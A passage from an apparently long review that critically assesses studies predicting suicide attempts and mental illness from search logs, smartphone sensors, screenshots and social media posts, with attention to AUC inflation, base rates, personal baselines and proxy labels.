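The order of the periods may also have inflated the AUC. People's searches change over the months because they move house, change jobs or take up new interests, so days further from the training data may look more unusual. The two weeks before the attempt are always the furthest away, so this gradual change could push the AUC above 0.5 even if nothing special happened before the attempt. Running the same test on random dates, or on people who made no attempt, would show how much of the 0.75 comes from gradual change.

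### Searches before a hospital admission

Admissions are easier to date than attempts because hospitals record them. *Internet Search Activity of Young People With Mood Disorders Who Are Hospitalized* (Moon, Van Meter and colleagues, 2021) covers the searches that 43 people aged 15 to 30 made in the three months before admission for suicidal thoughts or behavior. Twenty-seven (63%) made searches related to suicide, and 33 (77%) searched for help, most often for outpatient care. Only three looked for a crisis line. Nine searched for information that matched the method they had planned or used.

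The timing of the searches is less encouraging for building an alert. Of the 27 people with suicide-related searches, 14 made all of them at least four weeks before admission, so an alert triggered by those searches would have come at least that early. Only four people made all of theirs in the final week. Moon and colleagues suggest that the people who stopped searching early may have had more impulsive crises.

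The reviewers also knew why each patient was in hospital, and they used this to interpret ambiguous searches. That is reasonable in a study of what patients search for, but an automatic detector would not have this information. Some searches were about the admission itself, such as the rules of a psychiatric ward. People who are already considering going to hospital may make these searches, so they can come shortly before an admission without giving much warning of a crisis.

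Birnbaum, one of Moon's co-authors, led two studies that looked for changes in searches before other kinds of admission. In *Utilizing Machine Learning on Internet Search Activity to Support the Diagnostic Process* (2020), Birnbaum, Kulkarni and colleagues studied psychotic relapse in 38 young people with schizophrenia or a related disorder. They trained models to distinguish the four weeks before a relapse admission from the four weeks after discharge. Two of the three models reached an AUC of 0.71, but one of these found only 26% of the pre-relapse periods and the other 53%. A later review, *Psychotic relapse prediction via biomarker monitoring*, describes this as "some, but not strong predictive power".

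When the first of those two models flagged a period, it was right 77% of the time. But 42 of the 93 periods in the data came before a relapse, a far higher share than a clinic would see. If one period in 20 came before a relapse, about 15% of the same model's flags would be right. The weeks after discharge are also a questionable standard of health, since a person who has just come home may be adjusting to new medication or catching up on what they missed.

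The other study, *Identifying emerging mental illness utilizing search engine activity* (Birnbaum, Wen and colleagues, 2020), compared patients' searches in the year before a first psychiatric admission with those of 31 healthy volunteers. The volunteers searched more than twice as often throughout the year, but the patients' number of searches did not change significantly as admission approached. The 38 patients with mood disorders searched less in the mornings during the last six months, but the content of their searches did not change significantly. The 36 patients with schizophrenia or related disorders used fewer words about anger and perception in the second month before admission, whereas patients in the relapse study used more of these words before an admission. The studies' different comparison periods may explain the contradiction, but it would be unwise to treat either change as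 a warning sign.

A difference that lasts all year may help identify who is ill, but it can't show when a crisis is near. The same limit applies to studies that aim to detect who has a disorder. For example, *Detecting Individuals with Depressive Disorder from Personal Google Search and YouTube History* (Zhang, Acharyya and colleagues, 2020) used logs collected from 212 people, 99 of whom had moderate to severe depression, to detect who had the disorder.

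### The missing people who searched and had no crisis

Moon's figure of 63% is a kind of sensitivity. Moon and colleagues had no comparison group, so their data can't show the positive predictive value (PPV) of an alert triggered by such searches.

Suppose that, in a population of 100,000 young people, hospitals admit 100 for suicidal thoughts or behavior over three months, and that 63 of the 100 made a suicide-related search beforehand. The PPV then depends on how many of the other 99,900 made one too:

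| Share of the others who searched | Searchers not admitted | Searchers admitted | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 250 | 63 | 20% |
| 1% | 999 | 63 | 6% |
| 5% | 4,995 | 63 | 1% |

The first row uses a real but old figure. Wong, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Accessing Suicide-Related Information on the Internet*, analyzed three months of search logs from 2006 that the internet company AOL had released for about 657,000 subscribers. They found that 0.25% of subscribers had made a search containing the word "suicide". Moon and colleagues counted many searches that do not contain the word, so the share of subscribers who made the kinds of searches they counted is probably higher, and the PPV lower. Some of the AOL searchers weren't looking for anything about suicide, since the second most common query containing the word was the name of an adult website.

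Unlike the AOL logs, surveys can link people's searches to their histories of self-harm. Mars, Heron and colleagues (2015), in *Exposure to, and searching for, information about suicide and self-harm*, questioned 3,946 people in England at age 21 and told them to leave out searches for coursework or to help a friend. Of the 296 who had ever searched for information about suicide, 119 had at some point harmed themselves with suicidal intent. This high proportion shows that the searches are related to risk. But about 60% of the searchers reported no such history, and for those who did, the search and the self-harm could have been years apart.

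Even among psychiatric patients, searching is too common to single out the people at highest risk. Bojanić, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics of Suicidal Patients Who Engaged in Suicide-Related Internet Use*, surveyed 696 UK patients who had had suicidal thoughts or behavior in the past year. Three quarters had used the internet for suicide-related purposes, which included looking for help and expressing suicidal feelings online. Of these, 32.5% had attempted suicide in the past year, compared with 9.2% of the rest. That works out to 170 of the 186 patients who had made an attempt (91%) using the internet in this way, but also 353 of the 510 who had not (69%). Knowing about a patient's internet use would therefore raise the estimated chance of a past-year attempt only from 27% to 33%, whereas its absence is more informative, lowering the estimate to 9%. The survey did not establish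 which came first, so some of the internet use may have followed the attempt.

Interviews help explain the overlap. In *Using the internet for suicide-related purposes*, young people in the community described searching out of curiosity, to read about others who felt the same, and to find ways to cope, often for several of these reasons at once. They also said they searched more, and for more negative content, when their mood was low. A change in a person's searches may therefore be informative even if a single search is not, which supports comparing people with themselves, as Areán and Ren did. But many low moods pass without an attempt, and a personal baseline can't distinguish those from the ones that lead to an attempt.

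Search companies have records of huge numbers of people who searched and had no crisis, but they cannot tell which people those are. In *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019) followed anonymous users of Microsoft's Bing. One analysis, with more than 150,000 observations, looked at what people searched for over the next seven days, and about 40% made another suicide-related search. When some users stopped searching for suicide methods, the researchers could only speculate that they had found what they wanted or had harmed themselves, since the search log would look the same in either case.

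### How looking back distorts the picture

These studies rely on donated search histories, so they include nobody who died. The evidence on people who died is thin and depends heavily on who supplies it. *Suicide-related internet use among mental health patients who died by suicide* (Bojanić, Turnbull and colleagues, 2024) examined UK patients who died between 2011 and 2021. The 2025 survey reports suicide-related internet use in 8% of such patients, compared with 75% of the living patients who answered for themselves. Most of that gap probably reflects how much other people knew about the dead patients' internet use, so we can't tell from the 8% whether people who die search less than people who survive.

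Imprecise memories of dates limit the studies of survivors. Areán's participants reported 71 attempts. They could give the exact date of 33 and placed another 11 to within two weeks, and the researchers excluded the rest. A quarter of the 44 remaining dates could therefore be wrong by more than the full seven-day period. If an attempt happened earlier than the person remembered, the "before" period would include searches made after it, perhaps about injuries or treatment, and a model could appear to predict an attempt that had already happened.

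The search histories are incomplete. Moon and colleagues note that they could not see searches that were made in private mode, made on other search engines, or deleted before the download. They also note that other people may have used a participant's device, which would add noise. Deletion is a more serious problem because people may be most likely to delete the searches that reveal a plan, so a log could show fewer warning signs when the danger is greatest.

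Finally, the researchers started with a known attempt and checked whether the days before it were unusual. A working detector would have to score every week for every user without knowing which weeks come before an attempt. Exams, bereavements and breakups also produce unusual weeks, and a study that examines only the months before an attempt misses most of those weeks.

### What a prospective study would need

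A prospective study recruits people first and then follows them to see what happens. Comtois and colleagues ran the largest so far in the United States from 2022 to 2025. They enrolled 485 adults with current suicidal thoughts, asked them every two weeks whether they had attempted suicide, and collected their Google searches about every three months. They chose that interval because Google's settings can automatically delete a history after as little as three months. During the year of follow-up, 81 participants reported 124 attempts. The researchers have described how the study went but not yet how well the searches predicted those attempts. Ren's data probably come from the same cohort, since the two papers share a design and most of their authors.

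Comtois and colleagues had hoped to recruit 1,000 people and began with 15,120 sign-up records, 489 of which they identified as fraudulent. When they asked people to download their searches without help, they lost 77% of them at that step. Google also changed the structure of its files without warning and revised its rules on data sharing several times, so the researchers had to keep repairing their software. Of those who enrolled, at least 70% answered each survey, and 335 supplied searches covering the full year. The group was 68% women and 15% men, and the researchers warn that a general model trained on it may work poorly for men.

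Even in a group at such high risk, 124 attempts in a year amounts to about one for every 100 two-week periods. If a detector flagged 37% of the periods before an attempt and 10% of the others, about 4% of its flags would be correct.

Everyone in this cohort had suicidal thoughts at the start, so the data can help show when people at known risk are in danger, but not whether searches would distinguish them from the general public. Testing that would require people with no known risk, including many who make suicide-related searches for other reasons. *The Impact of Suicidality-Related Internet Use* (Sueki, Yonemoto and colleagues, 2014) is a partial precedent. It sampled from a pool of 744,806 internet users and followed up after one week and seven weeks, both with people who had gone online for reasons related to suicide or mental health and with people who had not.

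Testing whether a person's searches can warn of a suicide attempt would require a large study. Areán and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.4 million suicide attempts in the United States in 2017, or roughly one for every 230 residents. At that rate, researchers would have to follow about 23,000 people from the general population for a year to observe 100 attempts. They would have to fix the model, the cutoff and the warning period in advance, apply them to every week of every participant's history, and obtain death records to include people who died. They would also need to test whether searches add anything to a direct question about suicidal thoughts.

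Such a study would also affect what it measures. People who know that researchers will read their searches may search differently. An ethical study also has to offer help to participants who report that they are in danger, as Comtois and colleagues did, and that help may prevent some attempts that the searches would have predicted. Search companies could avoid much of the recruitment problem because they already hold the logs. Comtois and colleagues propose that scientists and companies test detectors together on company data inside a secure system, but report that companies have so far declined outside scrutiny of their own suicide-risk algorithms.

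## Can phone sensors and phone use show when someone's suicidal thoughts rise?

People search only occasionally, so even a complete search history has long gaps. Phones and wristbands record almost continuously, so they should be better at tracking suicidal thoughts that rise and fall within hours. But a detector can score well on such data just by identifying the people who have these thoughts most often. To show when these thoughts rise, it must also distinguish a person's worse hours from their better ones, and few studies have tested that separately.

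### From raw data to a risk score

*Conceptualization From the Sensors to Suicide-Related Outcomes* divides this research into four layers. A sensor, such as a GPS receiver, produces raw readings. Researchers compute features from the readings, such as hours spent at home. They then use judgment to interpret the features as markers of behavior, such as social withdrawal. Finally, they relate the markers to an outcome, such as suicidal ideation or a suicide attempt.

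Turning GPS data into measures of behavior also requires assumptions. In *Using Smartphone GPS Data to Detect the Risk of Adolescent Suicidal Thoughts*, Auerbach, Bloom and colleagues (2025) assumed a teenager's home was where the phone spent the most time between 2 and 6 a.m., and counted the hours it spent within 200 meters of there. They also calculated distance traveled and entropy, which measures how evenly people divide their time among places. The usual formula is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of time spent at each place. Someone who never leaves home scores 0, and someone who splits the day equally between home and school scores 0.69.

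In *Smartphone-Measured Sleep Health Risk Factors Detect Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors Among Adolescents*, Kirshenbaum, Pagliaccio and colleagues (2026) estimated sleep from the longest stretch of each day in which the phone did not move. They treated its start as bedtime and its end as the time of getting up. They discarded stretches of two hours or less and of 15 hours or more, but if someone leaves their phone in the kitchen all evening, the method can still count that time as sleep. Many wristbands measure the pulse by shining light into the skin. Researchers use the pulse to calculate heart rate variability, the variation in the time between beats, which tends to fall under stress.

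Researchers can turn features into a risk score in two main ways. They can train a model on many examples of features paired with the outcomes that followed, so that it finds weights that separate cases from non-cases, or they can leave out the outcomes and look for any break in a person's routine. Barrigon, Romero-Medrano and colleagues (2023) took the second approach in *One-Week Suicide Risk Prediction Using Real-Time Smartphone Monitoring*, which followed 225 outpatients in Madrid who had a history of suicidal thoughts or behavior. For each half-hour of the day, their app recorded distance traveled, steps, whether the patient was at home and whether the patient used any app.

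A clustering model reduced these 192 numbers to a single profile for the day, such as "active" or "quiet", with at most ten profiles per patient. A second model detected changes in the mix of profiles, such as a shift from a patient's usual five active and two quiet days a week to two active and five quiet. The system flagged a patient when the estimated probability of a change in the past seven days passed a threshold.

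### Which signals recur and which conflict

Researchers rarely test such models on data that weren't used to build them. *A systematic review on passive sensing for the prediction of suicidal thoughts* (Büscher, Winkler and colleagues, 2024) found 11 studies that related passive data to suicidal thoughts or behavior, but researchers held back part of the data for testing in only three. The 2026 scoping review of 14 studies classifies six as predictive, with AUCs from 0.56 to 0.89.

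Heart and skin signals have the best record, but it is weaker than it looks. The scoping review reports a significant link with suicide-related outcomes in all four studies it counts in this category, but a study needed only one significant measure to qualify. The count also excludes a study that included heart rate variability among its sensor features and predicted poorly. The AUC of 0.89 comes from a study of 59 people by Um and colleagues, whose model also used clinicians' ratings of depression. The outcome was also an item on a clinician-rated depression scale, so it is hard to tell how much the wristband contributed.

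Other signals have given conflicting or null results. Among 25 inpatients, electrodermal activity, the change in the skin's conductance as people sweat, helped predict how severe ideation was but worsened predictions of whether they had any. Measures of sleep and physical activity have mostly shown no link to ideation. In a series of seven patients, researchers tested five sleep measures against next-day ideation and found one significant link, in one patient.

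Asking people directly usually works better than passive sensing. Büscher and colleagues found four studies that compared passive data with self-report, and in three of them the passive data added nothing. The clearest example is *Ecological Momentary Assessments and Passive Sensing* (Czyz, King and colleagues, 2023), which followed 102 young adults for eight weeks after an emergency visit. Sleep, steps and heart measures predicted next-day suicidal thoughts with an AUC of 0.56. Answers to survey prompts reached 0.84, and adding the passive data did not improve on that. Among 2,459 first-year doctors, daily mood ratings alone predicted suicidal thoughts with an AUC of 0.74, and adding sensor data lowered it to 0.70.

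### Two and a half million screenshots

One possible reason for these results is that location and pulse don't show what a person is reading or writing. In *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models*, Jacobucci, Shao and colleagues (2026) collected that content directly. They recruited 79 adults who had had suicidal thoughts or behavior in the past month, and an app on each phone took a screenshot every five seconds while the phone was in use. For 28 days they also sent participants six EMA prompts a day, with two questions about wanting to die and thinking of taking their own life. Three participants supplied no screenshots and six never answered a prompt, which left 70.

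The team kept the 2.5 million screenshots taken in the two hours before an answered prompt. They labeled a screenshot "ideation" if the participant then chose anything above the lowest point on either question. By this definition, about a third of the answers counted as ideation, so the outcome is far milder than a crisis. Two participants went to hospital during a suicidal crisis, and none reported an attempt.

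The researchers then trained vision-language models, which process images as well as text, to predict the label from the screenshot. To score a prompt, they averaged the predictions for all the screenshots in its two-hour window. In one test, a temporal holdout, they trained the models on the first 70% of each person's prompts and tested them on the last 30%. In the other, a subject holdout, they trained on half of the participants and tested on the other half.

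| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Same people, later data: images | 0.83 |
| Same people, later data: text only | 0.79 |
| Same people, later data: only time, day and amount of phone use | 0.52 |
| New people: images | 0.50 |
| New people: text features | 0.56 |
| New people: simple word model guided by a crisis word list | 0.62 |

The third row shows that the image model's predictions depended on something in the content of the screens, not only on the time of day or heavy phone use. But for new people, the same kind of model did no better than guessing. Models with no training on these participants did little better, with AUCs of at most 0.58. One of them was trained on Reddit posts about mental health, which are very different from the fragments of menus, notifications and messages on a phone screen.

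The word list also seems to have added little to the AUC of 0.62. The researchers used a list of 276 crisis-related terms to pick the 30 screenshots with the most matches, then fitted a simple statistical model to all the words in them. When they picked 30 screenshots without the list, the AUC was 0.60. They also tried several refinements of the method, none of which did better, and reporting the best of several attempts tends to overstate performance.

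### Who is at risk, or when?

The 0.83 seems to mean that the model can tell when a person's suicidal thoughts rise. A small example shows why it need not. Suppose that person A reports ideation at 9 of 10 prompts and person B at 1 of 10. A detector gives every prompt from A a score of 0.9 and every prompt from B a score of 0.1. Between them, the two people have 10 prompts with ideation and 10 without, which makes 100 pairs to compare:

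| Prompt with ideation | Prompt without ideation | Pairs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | B's | 81 | Correct |
| A's | A's | 9 | Tie |
| B's | B's | 9 | Tie |
| B's | A's | 1 | Wrong |

A tie counts as half, so the AUC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. But each person's score never changes, so it contains no information about timing, and the AUC within each person is 0.5.

Jacobucci and colleagues ran the equivalent test on their best model. They replaced each prediction with the average of that person's predictions, which removed all the information about timing. The AUC rose slightly, from 0.83 to 0.86. When they calculated a separate AUC for each person, the median was 0.70, which is better than guessing.

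So the headline figure mostly reflects who is at risk, and much less when, because most of the pairs compare two different people. The test data contained 381 prompts with ideation and 742 without, which makes about 283,000 pairs. Nobody contributed more than 48 test prompts, so one person's own prompts could form at most 24 × 24 = 576 pairs. Even if every eligible participant had supplied that many, less than 8% of the pairs would have compared a person with themselves.

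The 0.70 is encouraging but imprecise. It covers only 39 of the 64 people with test data, because 19 never reported ideation in the test period and six always did. The median participant had 13 test prompts, too few for a precise individual AUC, and the middle half of the individual AUCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.80. According to the researchers, the model learns each person's usual level of risk during a calibration period, and changes in the score then help show when risk is higher.

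But researchers could learn a person's usual level of risk more simply, from the questions about suicidal thoughts that people must answer during the calibration period. Someone who reported ideation at most prompts in the first three weeks will probably report it often in the fourth. The comparison models that the researchers describe did not use these earlier answers, so it is unclear whether 2.5 million screenshots rank people any better than the answers would. The same doubt may apply to the 0.84 that Czyz and colleagues obtained from self-report.

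It is also uncertain how the model recognizes risk. It may rely partly on recognizing the phone, since a person's apps, contacts and screen layout stay much the same from week to week. That would explain why it lost its accuracy with new people. Among the 1,000 screenshots with the highest scores, the team found conversations about crises and requests for support, which are plausible signs of distress. They also found self-harm warnings that social networks had displayed, so some of the model's accuracy may come from the networks' detectors. With only about 35 people in each half of the subject holdout, Jacobucci and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether signs of ideation differ that much between people or whether the model had too few people to learn from.

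The model's probability estimates were also badly calibrated. They clustered too close to the middle, so people with high estimates reported suicidal thoughts much more often than predicted, and a standard correction barely helped. The researchers recommend using the estimates only to rank moments from lower to higher risk.

### Warnings a week ahead

Some studies predict more serious events over longer periods. Among the Madrid outpatients, Barrigon and colleagues recorded 18 suicide attempts and 14 emergency department visits for psychiatric care in six months. The visits may not have involved suicidal thoughts. Changes in routine predicted either kind of event within a week with an AUC of 0.78.

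Büscher and colleagues fault this study for not testing on separate data. This matters less than usual here because the model learned patients' routines without any information about their crises, so it had little opportunity to overfit to them. A bigger worry is that the researchers pooled days from all the patients, and a person with an irregular life may both trigger more flags and have more crises. Comparing each patient with their own past does not remove this problem, since the final score still compares patients with one another. Some of the 0.78 could therefore reflect who is at risk rather than when, as in the screenshot study.

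Auerbach and colleagues designed their test to avoid this. They followed 186 adolescents with psychiatric disorders for six months, during which 20 of them had a total of 33 suicidal events. These included attempts, attempts the person broke off, emergency visits and hospital admissions. When a participant's time at home rose by one standard deviation above their own average, the odds of an event in the following week about doubled (odds ratio 1.99, 95% interval 1.15 to 3.45). Time at home two or three weeks before an event had no such link, which fits a short-term warning sign. But the estimated chance of an event in a given week stayed below 1% even after a large increase in time at home.

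The team trained models on each participant's first three months and tested them on the last three. They excluded each person's general tendency to have events from the scores, so recognizing participants who had already had one did not improve a model's measured accuracy. With time at home as the only feature, the AUC was 0.64 (interval 0.50 to 0.78). None of the models that added distance, entropy or baseline information predicted events better than chance. No model could identify which participants would have an event later.

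More time at home also did not predict suicidal ideation in the following week. That is surprising if staying home is a sign of growing suicidal thoughts, but the test was weak because participants answered only 41% of the weekly surveys.

Kirshenbaum and colleagues analyzed sleep in 145 adolescents from the same project. They expected short sleep to precede suicidal events but found the reverse. When a participant's time in bed rose one standard deviation above their usual level, the odds of an event the next week were 1.85 times as high. However, the interval (1.01 to 3.28) only just excludes no effect, and the analysis depends on 18 events in 11 people. The finding may also not be independent of the result for time at home. A phone that lies still in a bedroom for most of the day adds to both measures, so both results could come from the same few weeks of withdrawal.

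### Words and late nights

Two more studies searched the 79 adults' screenshots for particular warning signs, but neither tested predictions on new data. In *Smartphone-based text obtained via passive sensing*, Ammerman, Kleiman and colleagues (2025) counted words from the 276-term crisis list in every ten minutes of phone use. The correlations with ideation were significant but tiny, at 0.05 to 0.07. People whose screens showed more words about suicidal thoughts tended to report more ideation over the month, which again concerns who is at risk. The results on timing were mixed. People were more likely to report suicidal planning when these words appeared more often than usual for them. But when words related to suicide methods appeared more often than usual, people were more likely to report no active ideation. Method-related words appeared in 46% of the ten-minute periods, so many of them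 probably had an everyday meaning.

Night-time phone use is similarly hard to interpret. In *Passive vs Active Nighttime Smartphone Use as Markers of Next-Day Suicide Risk*, Jacobucci, Jones and colleagues (2025) found that people who used their phones more than usual between 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. tended to report more suicidal ideation the next day, while more typing between 1 and 5 a.m. was associated with less ideation. The researchers suggest that messaging differs from scrolling because it puts people in touch with others. Short overnight breaks from the phone, which may indicate poor sleep, did not consistently precede more ideation. Ideation was higher after nights when the longest break lasted four to seven hours than after nights when it lasted seven to nine, but nights with a break of under four hours did not differ significantly from the seven-to-nine-hour nights.

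A detector that counted total screen time at night would combine use that looks harmful with use that looks protective. These findings also can't confirm one another, because they all come from the same 79 people, mostly white women from around one city in Indiana.

### A location model that failed on a larger group

The best larger test of whether phone signals carry over to other people concerns depression. In *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021) used the same methods to train and test a separate model in each of two groups of people who used a mood-tracking app. In a sample of 57 students, location data distinguished those with at least mild depression from the others with an AUC of 0.82. In a sample of 5,262 people from across the United States, the AUC was 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 achieved with demographic information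 such as age and sex.

Movement may mean different things in different people's lives, but that does not seem to be the whole problem. A distance that is short for a 22-year-old in a city may be long for a 78-year-old in the country, and separate models for groups of similar people should account for this. Müller and colleagues built such models for groups defined by age, gender, education, ethnicity, sexual orientation and urban or rural home, and for pairs of these characteristics. The AUCs averaged 0.52, and the best was 0.65. Grouping people by how they moved did not help either.

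That leaves the student model's AUC of 0.82 hard to explain. Students on one campus may live more similar lives than people in any group the researchers could form from the larger sample. But a sample of 57 is also small enough for chance to affect the result, and adding demographic data and step counts lowered the model's AUC to 0.72, a sign of overfitting. Either way, a high score in a small, uniform sample is weak evidence of how well a model would perform in the general population. The study compared people with one another, so changes in one person's movements could still be informative.

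Such changes seem to accompany symptoms in other disorders. *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study of stable outpatients in which more time at home was associated with worsening depressive symptoms, and visits to more places with manic symptoms. A system meant to detect both would have to treat a change in either direction as a warning, so it would also raise false alarms when people went on holiday. Predicting relapses is harder than tracking symptoms because relapses are rarer, and stable outpatients have few of them. For bipolar disorder and psychosis, much as for suicide, studies have found links with symptoms but little proof that phone data can give useful warning before a crisis.

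### When people stop answering

The same review describes an exploratory study of schizophrenia in which gaps in the phone data and the timing of survey answers were associated with later symptoms. The study did not correct for the number of tests, but its finding is relevant to all of this research because if people stop answering when they feel worst, models can't be trained or tested on those moments.

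Interviews suggest two reasons why people stop responding. In *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments* (2026), participants described crises in which they were unable to respond because they had lost self-control or felt detached from reality. Others may be unwilling to respond because they have decided to act and know that an honest answer will bring a phone call. But one participant who attempted suicide twice during the study had reported a plan beforehand.

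Evidence on how often this happens is thin and mixed. Jacobucci, Ammerman and Ram (2024), in *Examining Passively Collected Smartphone-Based Data in the Days Prior to Psychiatric Hospitalization*, found that two people answered fewer prompts before going to hospital in a suicidal crisis, but they call their inference from two cases conjecture. *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation* (2026) followed psychotherapy outpatients for a week and found that earlier suicidal ideation did not predict missed prompts. Kirshenbaum and colleagues found no link between missed surveys and suicidal events, but they had so few events that their interval ran from about a fifth to nearly three times the odds.

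These null results can't settle whether people miss prompts because they are in crisis. Earlier ideation can predict a missed prompt only if the crisis had already begun at the last answered one, and suicidal thoughts can surge and fade between two prompts. Jacobucci's team also applied their model to screenshots from the two hours before missed prompts and found almost the same predicted risk as before answered ones. But the model is only moderately good at distinguishing one person's higher-risk moments from their lower-risk ones, so it could easily fail to detect a difference. It also needs screenshots, and a person in crisis may have put the phone away.

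Kivelä and colleagues recommend that researchers contact participants who repeatedly miss prompts. This is a sensible precaution in a study, but missed prompts are an unreliable sign of a crisis. Participants in the screenshot study missed about 31% of their prompts. If they missed them at random, each person would miss three or more in a row about once every eight days.

Passive data also have gaps, although they were supposed to avoid this problem. In Madrid, only 52% of patients were still uploading data after six months. Barrigon's model fills gaps by averaging over what the missing data might have been, which works if the gaps are unrelated to risk. It would mislead if patients switched off the app or the phone because they were getting worse. Many people never agree to share such data. Büscher and colleagues cite an online sample of 70 people in which 44% shared their text messages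 and 20% their GPS history.

### What a personal baseline costs

These results favor comparing people with their own usual behavior. An evening at home is normal for one person and unusual for another, and a model that ignores the difference will constantly flag the person who usually stays home. Auerbach's team found that an increase in time at home preceded suicidal events, while participants' average time at home did not distinguish those who had events from those who didn't. The search-log detectors in the previous section also worked better when researchers trained them on one person's history.

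But a personal baseline takes time to build. Jacobucci's temporal holdout used the first 70% of each person's prompts for training, or about 20 days of six questionnaires a day. Participants also have to report ideation at some prompts and not at others for the model to learn the difference. A system like the one in Madrid doesn't need questionnaire answers, only enough ordinary days to establish a routine, but it can't distinguish a crisis from another change in routine, such as a new job. Calibrating a screenshot model also raises a privacy problem, because phones can run a small one but can't yet train it, so the images would have to go to a server.

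A baseline also depends on when monitoring starts. The weeks after discharge from a psychiatric hospital are among the most dangerous, and Kirshenbaum and colleagues cite the first 90 days as an example of a high-risk period. A 20-day calibration would take up more than a fifth of that period. It would also treat a patient's state just after a crisis as normal, so monitoring might flag a recovery as a warning sign and miss a return of the crisis. Even a good baseline becomes outdated as people change their phones and habits.

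A personal baseline can't help with new patients, who don't have one yet. Jacobucci and colleagues propose a two-stage system that uses a coarse word-based screen for new patients until a personal model is ready. With an AUC of 0.62, the screen would be only a little better than guessing. A clinic could instead ask new patients about suicidal thoughts, which it would have to do anyway to train the personal model.

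## What can social media posts reveal about the mental health of the person who wrote them?

Unlike phone sensor data, social media posts include what people say about themselves, and researchers can collect millions of posts without meeting the writers. As a result, most studies have plenty of text but no direct information about the writers' health. They instead use proxy labels, which are online behaviors that stand in for a diagnosis.

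### How the usual method works

Researchers collect posts and label some users as ill because they have mentioned a diagnosis or joined a support forum. They add a comparison group of users who have done neither, train a classifier on both groups' words, and test it on other users from the same dataset. The method takes little work and is easy to repeat in other languages. *SMHD* (Cohan, Soldaini and colleagues, 2018) used search patterns to find statements of diagnosis for nine conditions, so nobody had to label users by hand. *Detecting Signs of Depression in Tweets in Spanish* (Leis, Ronzano and colleagues, 2019) used the timelines of 90 Twitter users who mentioned having depression. *Linguistic Analysis for Identifying Depression and Subsequent Suicidal Ideation on Weibo* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared 3,196 members of a depression community on Weibo, a Chinese social network,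 with 5,167 other active users.

Early results were encouraging, including some from studies that asked people about their health. In *Forecasting the onset and course of mental illness with Twitter data*, Reece, Reagan and colleagues (2017) collected depression histories from 204 Twitter users and reported that their model compared favorably with general practitioners' average success in diagnosing depression. But the doctors' figures came from a different population, and 105 of the 204 Twitter users were depressed, a far higher share than most doctors see.

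### Three proxy labels tested on patients

*Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) tested whether models trained on proxy labels could recognize people with a clinical diagnosis of schizophrenia. The researchers built three models from Twitter data. For the affiliation model, they counted followers of a schizophrenia support organization as having the illness. For the self-report model, they counted people who had written that they had it. For the appraised model, two psychiatrists read each such statement along with the 20 posts around it, and the team kept only the people whose statements seemed genuine.

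Each model used up to 550 features, including both common words and phrases and measures of emotion and style. The researchers then applied all three models to 20 patients and nine healthy volunteers whom clinicians had assessed. For comparison, they trained a fourth model on other patients and volunteers from the same clinical study.

| Model | Training users (cases / comparisons) | AUC within its own dataset | AUC on the clinical test group | Patients flagged (of 20) | Healthy volunteers flagged (of 9) |
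|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | 861 / 539 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Self-report | 412 / 345 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Appraised | 153 / 107 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Patient | 68 / 46 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The model that scored highest on its own data scored lowest on patients. The appraised model found 15 of the 20 patients, but only because it flagged almost everyone.

The test included only 29 people, so these figures are imprecise. A model that guessed at random would score between about 0.27 and 0.73 in 95% of tests this size. The self-report and appraised models therefore can't be distinguished from guessing, and their scores are too close to each other to show that the psychiatrists' reading helped.

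Differences between the datasets, as well as the labels, may have contributed to the drop. The proxy models were trained on Twitter posts, while 99% of the posts in the clinical data came from Facebook, and most of the patients had private accounts. The patient model had an advantage because it was trained and tested on the same mix of posts. Ernala and colleagues compared the language on the two platforms and found a similarity of 0.98 for patients, where 1 is the maximum. But this is weak evidence that the platform didn't matter, because the self-report dataset was also 0.98 similar to the patients' posts and the model trained on it still failed.

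### Learning the topic instead of the writer's state

The affiliation model had an AUC of 0.20, meaning that it ranked the patient above the healthy volunteer in only 36 of 180 possible pairs. Chance alone would not easily explain a result that low, which suggests that the model had learned a real pattern unrelated to having schizophrenia. A support organization's followers can include clinicians, caregivers and charities, who often write about mental health, so words such as "illness" and "stigma" counted toward a diagnosis. The model flagged a healthy volunteer who wrote about taking a "mental screenshot" of some notes. It missed a patient who swore a lot, because swearing counted against a diagnosis. The appraised model missed another patient, who wrote mostly about travel and hobbies.

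Labeling people as depressed because they post in a depression forum causes the same problem. Nearly every post in such a forum is about depression, so a classifier can identify the posts by topic alone. It may score a recovered member who gives advice, or a parent asking about a child, as highly as someone who is currently depressed, and it may score a depressed person who writes about football as healthy.

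The choice of comparison group can make the task even easier. Ernala's team excluded from the comparison groups anyone who had mentioned schizophrenia, while everyone in the self-report group had publicly mentioned the illness.

Researchers can reduce the problem by classifying forum members only by what they write elsewhere. *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* (Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh et al., 2022) describes a study that did this for several disorders. Its F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and PPV on a scale from 0 to 1, rarely exceeded 0.5. The researchers still labeled people only by whether they had joined a forum.

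### The same people with a better label

Kelley and colleagues also measured how much a proxy label can inflate accuracy. They recruited 1,006 Twitter users, who completed questionnaires on depression and eight other aspects of mental health and shared a year of their tweets. A classifier reached an AUC of 0.83 when the researchers defined depression by whether a person's tweets contained depression-related keywords, but about 0.57 when they defined it by the questionnaire. Only half of the people who used the keywords met the questionnaire's cutoff for depression.

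Their main model predicted the depression score itself from tweets, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.16 with the true scores, which means it explained 2.5% of the variation between people. Using it would reduce the typical error in guessing a person's score by only about 1%. Age and gender alone explained slightly more of the variation, 3.9%, and adding the tweets raised this to 4.5%.

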